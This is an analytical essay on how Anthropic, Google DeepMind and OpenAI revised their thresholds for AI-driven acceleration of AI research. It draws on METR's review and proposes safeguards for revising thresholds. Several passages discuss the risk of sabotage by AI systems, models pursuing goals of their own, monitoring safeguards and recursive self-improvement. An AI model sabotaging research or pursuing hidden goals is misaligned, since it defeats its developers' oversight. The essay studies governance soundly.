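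The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to read it. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Messier work could be speeding up more slowly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an external review of the August report but had not, and thezvi urged it to request one next time.

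The main argument since then has been about what follows a doubling. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar figure for full recursive self-improvement, noting that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Both forecasts depend on the pace continuing to rise, which is disputed. METR's ratio shows that one period was about twice as fast as another, but not that the pace was still rising at the end, and the index scores from April to September looked more like a single jump. The forecasts therefore depend heavily on evidence from inside the company, most of which only METR and Anthropic have seen.

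Anthropic has responded partly by proposing rules for everyone. It wrote that "speed itself could become an important risk factor," and in October it set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027 to publish options for policymakers to target the pace of AI development directly, or to explain why it had decided not to publish them.

When Anthropic declared the threshold met, the four safeguards it had planned to complete by then were only partly ready. By October 19 it had finished its system for automatically finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and it considered the first phase of its experimental security projects broadly achieved. It was still carrying out alignment assessments, but had retired the formal goal covering them while it considered a better one. The fourth safeguard, comprehensive records of all critical AI development that AI would search for threats, had a target date of January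 1, 2027, seven weeks after the verdict. Because the verdict rests on future models, Anthropic could still finish the records before those models arrive, but only if the models take more than seven weeks to build or Anthropic holds them back until the records are in place.

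## Changing a baseline once it is in use

In November 2026, Anthropic declared its acceleration threshold met under wording that was only four months old. The company had changed the threshold four times in less than two years. A fixed baseline prevents drift only while the developer keeps it unchanged, and a few edits can shift it substantially even if each has a sensible reason.

| Policy | What crossed the threshold | Models at the time | Effect of the change |
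|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job, or doubling the 2018–2024 growth in effective compute | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | (First version) |
| March 2025 | The same two tests, now separate thresholds | All judged below both | Clearer |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Opus 4.6; Mythos Preview in internal use | Harder |
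| April 2026 | Replacing the whole research staff, or doubling the no-AI pace | Mythos Preview | Clearer about the quantity; baseline could be easier or harder |
| July 2026 | The same, but the pace must also double the fastest past pace without much AI help | Mythos 5, Opus 5, Model 2 | Harder |

### One threshold becomes two

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic demoted that threshold to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. It had decided that those abilities, at the level it first chose, did not justify such safeguards. The October 2024 policy also introduced the threshold for AI research.

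Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split that threshold in two without changing either test. Before the split, Anthropic required protection against theft by non-state attackers and expected to need stronger protection. Afterwards, the entry-level threshold required only protection against non-state attackers, plus a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. No model was over either threshold, so the split did not change any model's classification and mostly made the policy clearer.

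Six weeks later, Anthropic changed the safeguard instead of the threshold. It excluded more kinds of insider from the attackers its security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at the entry-level threshold was sabotage by the AI system. Those are fair reasons, but anyone who followed only the threshold would have missed that crossing it now required less security.

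### The entry-level researcher disappears

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

The changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement explaining it. There, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. The policy adds that if a careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones may set the pace. This explains why Anthropic stopped promising to maintain certain safeguards whatever its competitors did, but not why a junior researcher had become the wrong baseline.

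The removal and a less noticeable change in the burden of proof both made the threshold much harder to cross. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, and if it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed and apply safeguards. Under version 3.0, a model crosses when Anthropic determines that the model could double the pace of progress, so doubt can now delay safeguards.

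Mythos Preview shows how much this could matter. Neither the staff survey nor the automated tests clearly ruled out that it could replace an entry-level researcher, so under the 2025 policy Anthropic would have struggled to show that it was safely below the entry-level threshold, and would probably have had to treat it as over.

The practical consequences would have been modest, because most of the safeguards survived in another form:

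- **Security.** Anthropic still maintains its protections against non-state thieves, but now because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.
- **The case about misaligned goals.** This moved to Anthropic's separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, notes that this threat applied to Mythos Preview and some earlier models, and that Anthropic published a separate risk assessment.

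The new sabotage threshold is easier to cross than the entry-level one was, so Anthropic has to address misaligned goals sooner, but its obligation is weaker. In 2025 the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Since version 3.0 it has promised to describe the risk and its monitoring. It expects to meet the stricter standard but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The main loss from dropping the entry-level threshold was an early warning about automation, though the threshold was no longer easy to measure. Each version since February has included a remark that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but by July Anthropic had not replaced the entry-level one.

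### What exactly has to double?

Version 3.0 referred to a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean a model that doubles the pace at which AI improves or one that doubles researchers' productivity. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic specified in April that it meant the pace of AI improvement.

On the productivity reading, Opus 4.6 would already have been at the threshold, since the median respondent in Anthropic's February survey thought it had doubled their output. Mythos Preview, at about four times, would have been well past it. The choice of reading therefore determined whether Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was about to announce, crossed the threshold.

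Even so, this part of the change looks like a real clarification. The 2024 and 2025 policies defined acceleration by the growth of effective compute, a measure unrelated to how productive staff feel. The ambiguity arose when Anthropic shortened the definition in February, and it lasted five weeks.

The same edit changed much more than the ambiguous phrase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the years 2018 to 2024 and made the pace of progress without AI the baseline. It also added a second way for models to cross the threshold, by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. On its updates page, Anthropic described its April edits as minor and explained the point about productivity, but did not mention removing the dates. In the changelog, however, it acknowledged "some substantive changes", which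 it said brought the threshold closer to what it had intended.

Removing the dates from the baseline could have made the threshold easier or harder to cross. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, so the old threshold was 20. If the company, now bigger and with more chips, would manage 15 points a year without AI, the new threshold is 30. If ideas have become so hard to find that it would manage only 5, the new threshold is 10. Either way, the company has replaced a number that outsiders could estimate from public data with one that depends on its own judgment.

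Another edit made the threshold easier to meet. In February it depended on what a particular model could do, but from April it depended on whether Anthropic observed or expected a faster pace overall. This allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met in November while judging that its newest model did not meet it.

This makes another part of the policy ambiguous. Anthropic must obtain a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the acceleration threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no current model has, a literal reader could conclude that the requirement doesn't apply yet. Anthropic should clarify whether it applies in that case before its next Risk Report.

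### The July revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company added its fastest past pace as a second baseline so that steady progress would not count as acceleration, however much it depended on AI. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admitted that this had been difficult to put into practice.

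The revision made the threshold harder to cross, because a second baseline can raise the requirement but never lower it. If both baselines come from the same record, the new requirement is at least as demanding as the one based on the dated baseline, because the fastest stretch of a record can't be slower than its average. For example, if yearly gains were 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12 points, the average is 10 and the fastest three-year stretch averages 11. To double the baseline, the company would need 22 points a year instead of 20.

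The difference could be much larger in practice, because the new baseline has no fixed end date. The February baseline stopped at 2024, while the July one covers any period before AI began to contribute significantly, and Anthropic decides when that was. If the baseline included the faster progress that began in spring 2024, the threshold could nearly double.

Anthropic also changed some wording that the changelog doesn't mention. The April version required only that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration. Since July, further acceleration has to seem likely, which is a harder standard to meet and concerns the most disputed question in the subject.

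Whether the revision affected the August verdict depends on which measurements are used. Anthropic privately estimated that its research was moving at just under twice the no-AI pace, almost at the threshold under the April wording. But its published index scores had risen at roughly the old rate since April, and on those scores the new comparison with past progress put the company far below the threshold. METR's later figures, however, imply that today's no-AI pace is higher than the past pace, in which case the added comparison changes nothing.

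### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has made its acceleration level less specific. The company's first framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a significant speedup. In February 2025 the company replaced this figure with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The change could have made the level easier or harder to reach, because "substantially" could mean more or less than threefold.

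A later edit to Google's wording more clearly makes the level harder to reach. The February 2025 version covered a model that can be used, or has been used, to bring about such a speedup, but the current version covers only a model that has been used that way. Google can therefore wait until progress has accelerated before treating the level as reached.

OpenAI's two self-improvement levels both use 2024 as a baseline. No text of the rewrite it announced in August 2026 is known, so it is unclear whether that year will change. If AI has already doubled researchers' output since 2024, a rule that required another doubling from 2026 would require a fourfold increase over 2024. An editor could raise the threshold this way unintentionally, by updating the year to keep the document current.

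### Do thresholds move when models reach them?

thezvi expects them to. In a commentary on the August Risk Report, thezvi predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer will change the threshold or find some other way around it. The purpose of committing in advance was to avoid making such decisions during the rush to release a model, when people are good at finding reasons why a rule should not apply. thezvi would like developers to honour a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, and to accept some real costs in doing so.

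The dates fit this criticism. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely. Version 3.1 came five days before Anthropic announced that model, and version 3.4 came a week before the cutoff for the August Risk Report. But Anthropic was publishing a system card about every three weeks, so almost any date would have been close to some model's assessment.

In an older example from 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late under its three-month schedule, and that some tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin its policy called for. It then moved to a six-month schedule and dropped the fixed margin, arguing that nobody could yet calculate it reliably. The changes had plausible reasons, but they also replaced requirements the company had missed with ones it could meet.

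Developers argue that their first wordings were guesses, because nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 how AI would come to accelerate research. Some of the guesses were poor, since a model might do everything a junior researcher does without speeding up the company much if experiments are the bottleneck. Effective compute was also a poor choice for a company that had no metric for post-training. A developer that kept to such a rule might spend heavily on safeguards against the wrong danger, or overlook a real one that the rule did not cover.

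thezvi accepts part of this. If developers could never relax a rule, they would write only lenient ones. thezvi also expects them to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below a threshold, and thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good decisions about releases. The complaint is that the bar for relaxing a rule is too low, especially when a decision is pending.

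A change in wording can correct a mistake and also be convenient for the developer, so a good reason isn't enough to justify it. A useful test is whether the developer would have made the same change with no model near the threshold. The March 2025 split easily passes this test, as does the April clarification about productivity, which restored the original meaning. The removal of the entry-level threshold does not, because Anthropic dropped it just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it. The July revision is less clear. It addresses a real flaw, but Anthropic made it when its estimate under the old wording was just short of a doubling.

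Anthropic declared the threshold met anyway, four months after making it harder to meet. This is the best evidence against a cynical reading of the change, although Anthropic made the declaration only after METR had published its findings.

Frequent revision also makes a test harder to follow, because each fix adds a condition. The February test was a single sentence. By July it had two alternatives. One of them had two conditions, and one of those conditions had two baselines. thezvi found the new wording harder to parse. Even Cotra, who follows the subject professionally, left out one of the two baselines when summarising it. The public therefore has little chance of checking a verdict.

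### How to revise a threshold

A developer can correct a bad threshold without losing its baseline if it takes four steps:

1. Keep the old wording on record, with the changes marked and a reason for each.
2. Assess at least one model under both wordings.
3. State which past verdicts would change.
4. Have someone outside the company approve the change.

The model in the second step has to be close to the threshold, because a model far below it will pass under either wording, and testing it won't show what the change did. The right choice would have been Mythos Preview for Anthropic's February rewrite and Model 2 for the July revision.

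| Step | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording on record | Yes, with a changelog | Publishes each version separately | Publishes each version separately |
| One model under both wordings | Opus 4.6, in effect | None known | None known; rewrite pending |
| Effect on past verdicts | Only a general assurance, in April | None known | None known |
| Outside approval | No, but it consults an outside trust | None known | None known |

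Anthropic does the most to record its changes, and its records make it possible to trace this history. But they are weakest for the largest changes. Its updates page offers marked-up copies of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0, which removed the entry-level threshold. Anthropic has a better system for its safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of each goal the company has completed or meaningfully changed, with the date it was set and what became of it. In the policy, Anthropic also promises to try not to weaken those goals simply because it can't achieve them, but it makes no such promise about thresholds.

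Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 under both wordings, against the entry-level threshold on February 10 and against the new one in that month's Risk Report. The second verdict is of limited use as a comparison because METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the argument for it inadequate. Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, has a section on the updated threshold, which would be a natural place to publish a verdict under each wording.

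Outside approval is the step furthest from current practice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust must approve the choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports, but it can't block a new threshold. The policy also doesn't require advance notice, so new wording can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it.

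Anthropic already requires its external reviewers to have relevant expertise, good reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in the company. These requirements also suit the job of approving changes to thresholds, so Anthropic could ask the reviewers to do that as well as comment on risk. To avoid delaying urgent improvements, a change that makes a threshold easier to cross could take effect immediately, while one that makes it harder to cross would wait for approval. Until that approval, the company would judge any model already under assessment by the old wording.
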